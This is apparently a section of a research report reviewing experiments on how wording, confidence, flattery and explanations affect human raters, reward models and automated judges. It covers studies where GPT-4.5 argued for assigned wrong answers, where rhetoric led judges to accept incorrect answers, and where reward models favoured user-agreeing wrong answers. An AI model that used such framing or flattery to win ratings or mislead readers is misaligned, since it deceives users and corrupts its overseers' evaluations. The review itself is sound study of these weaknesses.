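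Reframing has much weaker effects in ordinary persuasive messages. O'Keefe and Hoeken found an average r of 0.016 for stressing gains versus losses, across 165 comparisons with more than 50,000 participants. An earlier meta-analysis, *The relative persuasiveness of gain-framed and loss-framed messages* (O'Keefe and Jensen, 2009), covered 53 studies of messages that encouraged people to get checked for diseases. Messages about the disadvantages of not getting checked were slightly more persuasive than messages about the advantages of getting checked (r = 0.04).

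Part of the explanation may be that Tversky and Kahneman's students had almost nothing but the framing to base their choice on. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a slight preference for or against risk could determine which one a student chose. People who read about cancer screening already have habits, fears and opinions, which one message will rarely outweigh. Raters probably face both kinds of situation. Framing should matter little when one answer is obviously better, but it could easily decide which answer a rater prefers when the two seem about equally good.

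### Changing a word's associations

Reframing can also mean replacing a word with one that has different associations. In *ENTRUST*, Chakrabarty, Hidey and Muresan (2021) cite American polls in which 20 percent of people favoured more spending on "welfare", but 65 percent thought the government spent too little on "assistance to the poor". The words' associations alone may not explain the difference. Respondents may have taken "welfare" to mean a few cash benefits and "assistance to the poor" to include food, housing and medical care, in which case they were answering different questions.

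Chakrabarty and Muresan's group built a system to make such substitutions automatically while keeping the literal meaning. They started with about 300,000 sentences that ChangeMyView users had written to justify their claims. A language model replaced emotionally charged words in them with words that fitted the context but had different emotional associations. The researchers then trained another model, BART, to restore the original sentences from the altered ones. The training input also included labels for the emotions that the original words evoked, so the researchers could later ask for words associated with trust. For each new sentence, the system produced several rewrites, and a separate model chose the one that followed most closely from that sentence.

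The system was tested on 100 arguments with politically partisan wording and 50 that appealed to fear or prejudice. Crowdworkers scored the results from 1 to 5, and two human experts rewrote the same arguments for comparison.

| Version | Meaning preserved | Trustworthiness (partisan arguments) | Fear (fear appeals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 3.24 | 3.36 |
| Simple word replacement | 3.00 | 3.08 | 2.54 |
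| ENTRUST | 3.30 | 3.52 | 2.39 |
| Human experts | 3.63 | 3.71 | 2.59 |

New wording changed how the arguments came across. ENTRUST reduced fear by almost a full point but raised trustworthiness by only 0.28. Simple replacement, which substituted words associated with trust wherever it could, made the partisan arguments seem slightly less trustworthy, so word associations alone were evidently not enough to increase trust.

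The meaning scores suggest that the rewriting also altered substance, since even the human experts averaged only 3.63 out of 5. In one example from Chakrabarty and colleagues, "targeted killing" became "extrajudicial execution". The two phrases may refer to the same event, but the second makes explicit that no court had authorised it. The researchers had also told the crowdworkers to mark a version down for trustworthiness or fear if it had changed the meaning. Those scores therefore combine a reaction to the wording with a judgment of its accuracy, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of connotation. It also didn't measure whether anyone believed the rewritten arguments more.

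### Redefinition

Redefinition changes what a word refers to, unlike the polls about welfare, which used a different word for roughly the same policy. Experiments that vary only a definition and measure persuasion are hard to find, and none of the 30 choices in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review is a change of definition. The case that redefinition is a powerful way to persuade people is therefore mostly philosophical.

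Stevenson starts from the premise that words acquire their emotional force through long use. People who have learned to approve of "temperance" or "freedom" from how others use those words don't lose that approval as soon as a speaker redefines them. For a while, at least, the approval attaches to whatever the new definition covers. The poll results give this premise some indirect support, since they suggest that a word can affect opinions partly independently of what it refers to.

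The other part of the argument is that a persuasive definition, such as the heavy drinker's "real temperance", passes for an ordinary clarification of terms. Once listeners accept the definition, the conclusion follows. Someone who checks the reasoning step by step will find no mistake, because the disputed claim is in the definition itself.

Readers can guard against redefinition by banning the disputed word and asking whether any disagreement is left, a method the philosopher David Chalmers recommends in a 2011 paper on verbal disputes. In the redefined medical answer, a reader would replace "the chance of disease" with "the share of ill people whom the test detects", which makes the change of question obvious. How often hurried readers do this is unknown, so the argument shows how redefinition could work but not how often it does.

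An experiment would also need a control group, because people make the same mistake even without a redefinition. In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys put a similar question to 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals. The correct answer was about 2 percent, and 27 of the 60 said 95 percent. To attribute readers' wrong figures to a redefinition, a researcher would have to show that fewer readers got the figure wrong when the answer gave the same facts without redefining anything.

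### High ratings for empty content

The studies so far tested how much wording added to messages that had some content. In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly tried to remove the content. They hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on mathematics and human behaviour, and had him lecture on the use of game theory in training doctors. They coached him to be lively and charming while filling the talk with contradictions, invented words and conclusions that didn't follow. Eleven psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers heard him in person, and two further groups, totalling 44 people, watched a recording. Most of their answers to a questionnaire were favourable, and many said he had stimulated their thinking.

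The study is famous, but its design was weak. The researchers had no second lecture for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether a talk with real content would have scored higher. They didn't test what anyone had learned, and the audience knew little about game theory. Several of the questions were also about things Dr Fox did well, such as whether he seemed interested in his subject and presented it in an interesting way, so favourable answers to those were correct.

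Ware and Williams answered some of these objections in 1975 by recording six versions of a lecture. They combined two levels of expressiveness with three amounts of content and tested the students afterwards. Students rated the expressive lectures higher, but they also did better on the test after watching them. An engaging manner may help people learn by holding their attention, in which case part of the higher rating was deserved. In 1982 Abrami, Leventhal and Perry reviewed a dozen such experiments. Expressiveness had a large effect on ratings and a small one on test results, while the amount of content had a larger effect on test results than on ratings. These experiments are better evidence than the original lecture that style can raise ratings more than it raises learning, because the researchers varied style and content separately and measured learning.

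Peer and Babad showed the original recording to new groups of students in 2014. The ratings were again high, even when the researchers changed the questionnaire to discourage automatic agreement. The students enjoyed the lecture, but when asked directly whether they had learned anything, they did not think they had. If a developer asks raters only which answer they prefer, the resulting score combines how much they enjoyed an answer with how informative they found it. Separate questions might distinguish the two, at least when the content has as little substance as Dr Fox's lecture.

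People find it harder to spot an empty explanation when it includes something that looks like evidence. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view, while the bad one merely restated the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans or a part of the brain, which added nothing to the explanation. Among people with no training in neuroscience, this addition made the bad explanations nearly a point more satisfying on a seven-point scale and left ratings of the good ones almost unchanged, so the gap between them shrank by about half. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a loss of discriminability than a general shift towards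 approval. The addition did not mislead neuroscience experts.

One objection was that the versions with neuroscience were longer, and people may simply prefer longer explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins tested this in 2015 and found that length and neuroscience independently made explanations more satisfying. They also asked people to choose between a good and a bad explanation, much as raters choose between two model answers. Most people picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

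## Experiments with people rating model-written text

Hosking and colleagues ran one of the first controlled experiments on how the tone of a language model's answer affects the people who rate it. They had five models from 2023 summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They used five versions of the prompts. Four began with an instruction to use either an assertive tone, a cautious tone, complex language or simple language, and the fifth had no style instruction. The raters never saw these instructions.

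Three separate groups of crowdworkers made 7,200 annotations of the 1,500 answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another looked for seven types of error, and the third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error.

### Missed errors in assertive answers

The table gives the share of answers in which each side found a factual error or a misrepresentation of something in the request. It excludes refusals.

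| Style instruction | Factual error: crowdworkers | Factual error: researchers | Misrepresentation: crowdworkers | Misrepresentation: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found more errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found fewer. In the assertive answers, the researchers found a factual error about eleven times as often as the crowdworkers did, compared with less than twice as often in the cautious answers. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers marked.

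Crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but few can have done much of this. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers checked, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. An assertive tone may have its largest effect under such time pressure, when raters have to choose which claims to look up.

The totals can't show whether tone made crowdworkers less able to tell flawed answers from sound ones or changed how readily they marked errors. Distinguishing the two would require both how often they marked an error in a sound answer and how often they missed a real one.

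Overall quality correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and, more weakly, with complexity (0.53), but both correlations are observational. In the experimental comparison between style instructions, the cautious answers got the lowest quality scores and the assertive ones scored slightly above the baseline. Tone may not explain the whole correlation between assertiveness and quality, because an answer's general quality could also have influenced how assertive it seemed. An attention check in an earlier part of the study gives a reason to suspect this. Raters saw some answers that belonged to a different request and marked them down for factual accuracy, although their instructions said to judge the facts regardless of the request. A generally bad impression had apparently affected how they judged the facts.

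### What else the instructions changed

Instructing a model to sound assertive or cautious also changes the content of its answers. When asked for a sloe gin recipe without a style instruction, the model Command produced one that involved pricking 500 grams of sloes and putting them in a jar with sugar and spices. Under the assertive instruction, its recipe involved boiling half a cup of sloes with sugar and water. Under the cautious instruction, it produced a disclaimer about not knowing much about sloe gin, followed by a description of how to make ordinary gin. A rater who preferred either sloe gin recipe to the cautious answer was responding to a difference in content. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent.

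The researchers' own error counts are a weak standard for measuring such changes, because the researchers had a hypothesis about the result and because the sample was small. If the 300 answers were spread evenly over the five styles, each of their percentages is based on about 60 answers, and the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 percent amounts to two or three answers. The fall in the crowdworkers' counts, from 7.1 to 2.2 percent, is based on several times as many answers and is harder to attribute to chance. Since the researchers found no matching fall in real errors, it seems fairly safe to conclude that raters overlook more errors in assertive answers, though how many more is uncertain.

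Hosking and colleagues also found that, at a given level of rated quality, answers from Meta's Llama 2 sounded more assertive than those from the other models. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, so the researchers offered this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. But the models also differed in size, training data and developer. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command, the "humblest" of the models. A better test is to compare the same model before and after RLHF, as Wen and colleagues did.

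This study is the closest in this section to paid rating work. Its raters were paid crowdworkers who saw two answers at a time under ordinary instructions, and it measured both their quality ratings and their judgements of correctness. Developers may use better-trained raters and give them more time, which would probably reduce the number of missed errors.

### Rating, verification and belief

Hosking and colleagues had some people rate answers and others verify them. A rating measures how good an answer seems, while verification checks whether it is right. A third outcome is whether the reader's beliefs change, and all three can differ. For example, someone who reads that a positive test means a 99 percent chance of disease might rate the answer highly for clarity, then look up the figure and end up believing the correct one, 9 percent. Preference training uses only the rating. Newer experiments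 have mostly measured outcomes other than ratings, so they apply less directly to rating work.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants then chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. Because they never saw an answer, the wording could not change the answer's content, so this design separates framing from content more cleanly than an instruction to a model does.

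In all the languages tested, participants relied heavily on answers with confident openings. Each person did the task in English and one other language, and those who did it in Japanese ignored expressions of doubt more often in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers use such expressions more often in ordinary conversation, so readers may take "I think" as politeness. If so, training a model to hedge its doubtful answers may not have the same effect in every language. Removing confident phrases may not reduce reliance either, because according to Rathi and colleagues, people rely even more on replies that express neither certainty nor doubt than on emphatic ones.

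It can be reasonable to trust a confident reply more if the model is right more often when it sounds confident. The researchers had three models answer about 7,500 exam questions in each language and add an expression of certainty or doubt. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it expressed strong certainty, though 15 percent of those answers were wrong (11 percent in English and 18 percent in Mandarin). The larger of two Llama 3.1 models was wrong in 39 percent of its most certain answers, and its accuracy hardly varied with the confidence it expressed.

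The experiment measured a choice about checking, not a quality rating or a judgement of correctness. The result applies to paid rating to the extent that raters use tone to decide which claims to look up. Tone should matter less to raters, who see the whole answer and may know something about the subject, than it did to these participants, who had almost nothing else to go on.

### Advice from a model that is always wrong

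Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how conversations with an adviser changed people's beliefs. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with the adviser for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each conversation. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned and was allowed to say false things.

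The researchers randomly assigned whether the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants chose the model's answer at the end of that conversation.

| Final question | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Model previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
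|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Participants who learned the correct answers adjusted their trust to the model's record, though imperfectly. Without that feedback, the record made no significant difference. The researchers estimate that the unsure participants would have switched about 40 percent of the time by chance, so their figures are less alarming than they look. For the confident participants this estimate was about 3 percent, so it is more worrying that 48 percent gave up a correct answer for a model that had been wrong four times in a row. The first two experiments took place at different times, but in the third the researchers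 assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern.

In the third experiment, some participants got a one-line hint that named an answer without explaining it. In the final round, where the model was always wrong, conversations changed 42 percent of participants' answers and hints changed 17 percent. The comparison was randomised, but conversations added arguments and invented facts as well as framing, so the difference can't be attributed to framing alone.

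Explanations also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier rounds without feedback, participants who disagreed with the model and read its explanations came to agree with it in 81 percent of conversations when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. With hints, the figures were 25 and 32 percent. In signal detection terms, explanations made people more willing to accept any answer, but also raised their discriminability (d′) from about zero to roughly 0.9. The researchers didn't plan this comparison in advance.

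The improvement probably depends on what people already know. Across the experiments, the model had almost no advantage in arguing for a true answer when participants were 50 percent confident in their own answers. The advantage grew to an estimated 17 percentage points when they were 90 percent confident. Nearly all of it came from confident participants who were right, because they became harder to talk out of their answers. Raters often judge answers on subjects they know little about, where this protection would be weak.

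In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 changed participants' answers in 83 percent of first-round disagreements, while other participants acting as advisers did so in 50 percent. When arguing for a correct answer, human advisers made a false statement in 35 percent of conversations and GPT-5 in 5 percent. Participants may have found GPT-5 more convincing because it made fewer false statements.

Participants' judgments of a model could reflect its unreliability even when their choices did not. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61 percent still followed its advice on the last question. In the second, they guessed that the model with the perfect record had made fewer errors, but followed all three versions equally often.

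The results apply only partly to rating work. Raters who never learn whether their judgments were right resemble the participants who got no feedback. But the participants weren't allowed to look anything up and earned nothing extra for accuracy, and Jones and colleagues had told the model to persuade them. Most were undergraduates at one American university, and none was comparing answers written for somebody else.

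### Flattery and acknowledgement

These experiments randomised track record, feedback and explanation. To study rhetorical moves, Jones and colleagues had another language model label 3,563 conversations for 14 features. They then used regressions to test which features predicted that a participant who had disagreed with the model would adopt its answer. The table shows the four features that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. An odds ratio above 1 means that these participants were more likely to adopt the model's answer when the feature was present.

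| Feature | Tested alone | Tested together with other features | In the model's first message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.55 | 1.83 | 2.49 |
| Misleading statements | 1.51 | 1.58 | not significant |
| Appeals to authority | 0.56 | not significant | not significant |
| Acknowledging the participant's view | 0.39 | not significant | not significant |

If a model would otherwise succeed in 70 of 100 conversations, an odds ratio of 1.55 corresponds to 78 successes, 2.49 to 85 and 0.39 to 48.

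Acknowledgement, as in "I get why you'd think that, but", is the feature closest to a concession. (Jones and colleagues use "concession" to mean a model giving up its assigned position.) In the first column, acknowledgement is associated with less persuasion, perhaps because the models did it more when the participant had started out disagreeing and when their own position was false. Both make persuasion harder, and although the regressions adjust for whether the position was true, they can't capture everything that made a participant resist. The association was also no longer significant once the researchers included other features, such as whether the participant objected or asked probing questions. The raw counts of concessions on ChangeMyView also don't account for differences in how hard people were to persuade.

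With flattery, the bias may run in the opposite direction, because a participant's growing agreement may prompt the model to praise them. The models flattered more when they were arguing for the participant's original answer. The researchers tried to limit this bias by analyzing only the model's first message and adjusting for the length of the participant's opening message, whether it was a statement or a question, and whether it objected or probed. In that analysis, flattery was the only feature that still predicted success.

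This makes an effect of flattery more plausible, but participants always wrote first. Someone who opens with "I wasn't sure about this one, could it be B?" invites praise and is also easy to persuade, and the adjustments would account for only some of that. Jones and colleagues say that a causal claim needs an experiment that assigns flattery at random. Flattery is also not essential for persuasion. GPT-5 was highly persuasive even though it flattered participants in 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

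### Judging what would persuade someone else

Two other studies had paid crowdworkers compare texts in pairs, as preference training does, but asked which text was more persuasive. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, took 100 opinions from ChangeMyView. For each opinion, three crowdworkers read a human comment from an exchange that had won a delta and a counterargument by GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model when the study used it in December 2024. They chose the one they thought more likely to change the original poster's view. The majority chose the model's counterargument in 83 of the 100 cases.

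The crowdworkers were guessing about another person's beliefs. The human comments came from exchanges that had changed a poster's mind, but nobody showed the model's comments to the posters. The comparison may also have been unfair to the human writers. When a commenter changed a poster's mind, the researchers counted all of that commenter's earlier comments in the thread as persuasive, so some human texts were probably fragments of a longer exchange. The model, however, wrote a complete argument in response to "You have one chance to change my view". The researchers didn't control for length or topic in this part of the study.

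Wording was one of several differences between the texts. Automatic classifiers detected expressions of trust, such as "I understand your perspective", in nearly all the model's comments but few of the successful human comments, which more often conveyed knowledge. Dönmez and Falenska therefore chose pairs according to which of these qualities each text had, and found that the preference for the model stayed about the same. Expressions of trust can't fully explain the preference, since crowdworkers preferred the model even when the human comment contained them too. But every model comment in the comparison expressed trust, so the study can't show whether crowdworkers would have preferred the model's comments without it.

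A majority of the crowdworkers also agreed with the content of 92 of the model's comments, compared with 66 of the human ones. Their agreement may predict ordinary ratings better than their guesses about the posters do, because a rater who agrees with an answer has an obvious reason to score it higher.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared perceived persuasiveness with success under formal rules of debate. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 or Mistral Medium. They held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. A debater lost by accepting the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own. In 9,702 judgements, 3,234 crowdworkers read pairs of excerpts from different debates and chose the speaker with the more persuasive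 arguments.

The researchers turned each set of results into a ranking. The nine AI systems took the top nine places for perceived persuasiveness. In the ranking by debates won, a student came first, and students held five of the top ten places. (The paper says six, but its table lists five.) The system that crowdworkers found most persuasive, a version of GPT-4o that could look up arguments, came thirteenth in that ranking. The two rankings ordered 38 percent of pairs of debaters differently, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the rankings were unrelated.

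Robinson and colleagues call the ranking by wins "logical" persuasiveness, but that label is too strong. The AI debaters decided for themselves whether they had conceded, so a system's readiness to concede could determine whether it lost, regardless of how good its arguments were. Mistral Medium, which did well, never debated a human. The study covered one topic and included no significance tests. The results show that the texts people found persuasive often came from debaters who did not win, but the ranking by wins can't serve as a reference standard for sound reasoning.

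The crowdworkers' own ranking is more useful for understanding preference training, even though they were asked a different question. Individuals often disagreed about a pair of excerpts (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.19). But the overall ranking was almost the same for men and women, and for people on the left and in the centre. People on the right produced a fairly similar one. The preference for the AI systems' arguments was therefore widely shared, so hiring more raters of the same kind would average out individual differences but not remove that preference.

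## Experiments on reward models and automated judges

During training, reward models and automated judges produce far more scores than people do, and are easier to experiment on. A researcher can give a judge the same answer many times and change only the text around it. Cai and colleagues did this with multimodal judges, which take images as well as text, using the JUPE benchmark.

JUPE's main set has 180 questions, each about a chart, a medical image or a picture of the kind that models often misdescribe. GPT-5.4 mini got 84 right and 96 wrong, and it also wrote the explanations. A plain justification gives reasons for the answer in 80 to 100 words. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step reasoning the model wrote as it answered. The persuasive explanations are rewrites of that trace, each using one of the 41 techniques. The judge picks one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to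 "definitely correct", and the two lower verdicts count as a rejection.

The table gives averages over the 14 judges. The last two rows are controls, in which the explanation did not support the answer.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in criterion (c) | Change in discriminability (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
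| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

All three kinds of supporting explanation lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by similar amounts, between 12.5 and 13.8 points. With a supporting explanation, judges accepted 36 to 39 percent of even the wrong answers they had marked "definitely incorrect" without one. A little of this is inconsistency, because judges also accepted 10 percent of these answers when the explanation was vacuous.

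Cai and colleagues ran the commercial judges on the lowest reasoning setting available. At that setting, GPT-5.4 answered only 59 percent of the questions correctly, although the study included only questions it could answer with extended reasoning. In a separate test, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers even when the researchers asked judges to reason before giving a verdict. More reasoning may reduce the effect, but it evidently doesn't remove it.

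### From rejection rates to a criterion shift

The formulas for d′ and c use the share of correct answers accepted (H) and the share of wrong answers accepted (F), so rejection rates have to be subtracted from 1.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ = z(H) − z(F) | c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.767 | 0.576 | 0.729 | 0.192 | 0.537 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 0.874 | 0.703 | 1.146 | 0.533 | 0.613 | −0.84 |

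The criterion moves by about −0.38, and discriminability rises by less than 0.08. Both figures come from pooled means, so they describe a hypothetical average judge. Cai and colleagues calculated both changes for each judge and then averaged them, which gives −0.39 for the criterion and +0.04 for discriminability.

The same pooled rates show why accuracy hides the effect. Without explanations, the average judge accepts about 64 of the 84 correct answers and 55 of the 96 wrong ones. With plain justifications, it accepts about 73 and 67. It makes 9 more right verdicts on the correct answers and 12 fewer on the wrong ones, so accuracy falls only from 58.4 to 56.6 percent. But it accepts 78.3 percent of all answers, up from 66.5 percent, although only 46.7 percent are correct.

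A developer who used the acceptance rate to estimate GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy on these questions would therefore overestimate it by about 20 points when the answers had no explanations and 32 points when they did. The error is worst when comparing models. If two models were equally accurate but only one explained its answers, that one would appear about 12 points better.

The judges' preference for coherent reasons could be sensible in ordinary use, where an answer with such reasons may well be right more often than one without. In JUPE, coherent reasons don't indicate correctness, because right and wrong answers alike have them. They are also a weak sign of correctness in preference training, where a policy can learn to write good reasons for any answer.

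### Support for the answer matters more than rhetoric

The controls test whether judges respond to what an explanation contains or just to its presence. The vacuous explanation is a fixed paragraph about "several key visual elements" that names none of them and could accompany any answer. The mismatched explanation is a reasoning trace from another question in the same field, so it sounds right for the subject but supports a different answer.

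Vacuous explanations made judges slightly stricter, so longer or more serious-looking text is not enough to win acceptance. The control isn't perfectly neutral, because the vacuous paragraph ends by claiming only "moderate confidence", and some of the extra strictness may be a response to that hedge. Four people who checked a sample also found the vacuous text harder to read than the real explanations.

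Mismatched explanations made all 14 judges much stricter, raising the share of correct answers they rejected from 23.3 to 54.0 percent. The judges were instructed to assess only whether the final answer was correct, which a mismatched explanation does not change, so they were evidently treating the quality of the explanation as evidence about the answer. They also used the images, since discriminability fell in 40 of 44 comparisons when Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges.

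Adding rhetoric to the supporting text made no difference on average. The models that rated the explanations scored threats as the most rhetorical technique and packing in information as the least. Threats lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, and packing in information lowered it by 14.4. Across all 41 techniques, the correlation between rhetoric and this effect was zero.

JUPE's closest test of framing, as this report defines it, is its comparison of persuasive and ordinary explanations, which support the same answer with much the same evidence. The large effect comes from including any argument for the answer. Other researchers have found that text designed to fool automated graders can inflate scores, but JUPE's ordinary explanations were enough to shift the verdicts.

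The experiment hardly tested heavy rhetoric, so the zero correlation does not show that rhetoric never works on judges. No technique averaged more than 2.97 out of 5 for rhetoric, compared with 1.52 for the plain justifications. The instructions kept the rhetoric mild by requiring the model to preserve the original evidence and invent no visual details. Appeals to positive emotion had the smallest effect (9.1 points), but the ranking of individual techniques is also unreliable because it varied widely from judge to judge.

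### Judges that resisted, and questions they could answer

Two judges rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with a plain justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5 percent without an explanation to 67.7 percent with the justification, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1 to 38.5 percent.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's criterion moved by about the same small amount whether the explanation supported the answer or was vacuous, so the content seems to have had little influence. GPT-5.6 Luna's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) rose by 0.50 with plain justifications and by 0.29 with vacuous explanations. The second gain is odd, because a fixed paragraph can't carry information about which answers are right. Chance may be part of the reason, since Luna ran on a setting that makes its output vary between runs, and its 10-point change amounts to ten answers. On a separate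 set of questions, however, explanations made Luna accept more wrong answers.

Of the other twelve judges, the eight with openly available weights lost about 20 points on wrong answers, while the four commercial ones lost between 4 and 13. Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model tested, fell the most, from 66.7 to 27.1 percent.

Cai and colleagues tested whether judges lean on explanations only when they can't answer a question themselves. They took 70 easy questions and had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers. The judges got 93 percent of the questions right on their own. They rejected 84 percent of the wrong answers when no explanation was given and 77 percent when a persuasive one was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, yet its rejection rate still fell by 6 points, so being able to answer a question protects a judge only partly. Because all the answers were wrong,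 this test can't show whether the judges' criterion or their discriminability changed.

Visual support can also make judges less likely to reject wrong answers. On another set, about objects in photographs, 12 judges rejected 73.0 percent of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5 percent with a plain justification. Rejection fell to 50.3 percent when the photograph also had a red box around the object that the answer named. The box showed where that object was but gave no evidence that it was the right one.

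### Reward models and expressions of doubt

Experiments on reward models have come closer to changing only the wording, because adding a hedge such as "I think" takes just a few words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, to score answers about capital cities that were phrased with common expressions of certainty or doubt. The average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's") and −1.86 for hedged ones ("I think it's").

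If D is the difference between two reward scores, the implied probability that a person would choose the higher-scoring reply is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)).

Based on the average scores, a plain reply would beat an emphatic one about 96 times in 100 and a hedged one more than 99 times in 100. These figures are rough because they come from applying the formula to averages. By their description, Zhou and colleagues also scored bare openings such as "I think it's", which are rare in the text used to train reward models.

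Zhou and colleagues then found far weaker preferences in four of the data sets used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of chosen ones, and emphatic expressions appeared in 2.95 percent of rejected texts and 2.72 percent of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones and 8 percent less often than emphatic ones.

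Zhou and colleagues conclude from this that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. The claim that raters don't favour certainty is well supported, since they chose plain texts over emphatic ones. The claim that they are biased against hedges is less well supported, because plain texts beat hedged and emphatic texts by the same 9 percent, and a hedged answer in natural data may also be a worse answer. But although the preferences in the data are small, the differences in the reward scores are very large, and a policy trained on those scores would learn to avoid hedges almost entirely.

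The models' own wording was consistent with this. GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models used more hedges than emphatic expressions before RLHF, and the pattern reversed in the versions trained with it. For LLaMA-2, though, the comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the earlier training on example answers.

A model that avoids hedges also discourages checking. Like Rathi and colleagues' participants, the 25 people in an experiment by Zhou and colleagues relied heavily on plain replies. They did so close to 90 percent of the time, but chose to look up about 90 percent of hedged answers.

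Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that newer reward models also gave hedged answers lower scores. They tested five models, including the OpenAssistant model and one that led a major benchmark for reward models. Each answer began either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Every question had a known answer, so the experiment could directly compare the effect of wording with that of correctness.

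Their ideal reward model scores a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. A hedged wrong answer ranks above a direct wrong one because the hedge warns the reader. Someone might dispute that ranking, but it's hard to defend scoring a correct answer below a wrong one because the correct one is hedged. The table gives simple averages over the four question sets.

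| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

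Skywork-Llama-8B led the benchmark but scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one less than half the time. Hedges lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five models. The older OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell the least, mainly because it was close to chance even without hedges. That model also penalized hedged wrong answers less than any of the newer models did, so Zhou and colleagues' result wasn't just a quirk of an early reward model.

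The one exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on a set of questions with unusually plausible wrong options, where it gave the hedged wrong answer the higher score 62.6 percent of the time. On the other three sets, it favoured the direct wrong answer, like the other models.

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models penalise hedging less on hard questions than on easy ones, which would be reasonable. They separated the questions that each reward model ranked correctly from those it got wrong. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version every time in both groups. A policy trained on such scores would gain nothing by hedging only on the questions it is likely to get wrong.

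### Length, agreement and familiar style

Some reward models favor longer answers, while others penalize them. Fein and colleagues had a language model pad correct solutions to school mathematics problems to more than twice their length, without changing the result. The OpenAssistant model ranked the correct solution above a wrong one 50 percent of the time before the padding and 84 percent after it. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the figure fell from 81 to 56 percent. Fein and colleagues suggest that the developers of newer reward models tried to remove a preference for long answers and overcorrected. Training might therefore push a policy toward longer or shorter answers, depending on the reward model.

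All five reward models sometimes favored a wrong answer that agreed with the user. Fein and colleagues used only questions on which the reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The share of questions on which the model then favored the user's answer ranged from 24 percent for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63 percent for the OpenAssistant model. This effect goes beyond framing because it changes which answer scores highest, but a few words in the prompt caused it.

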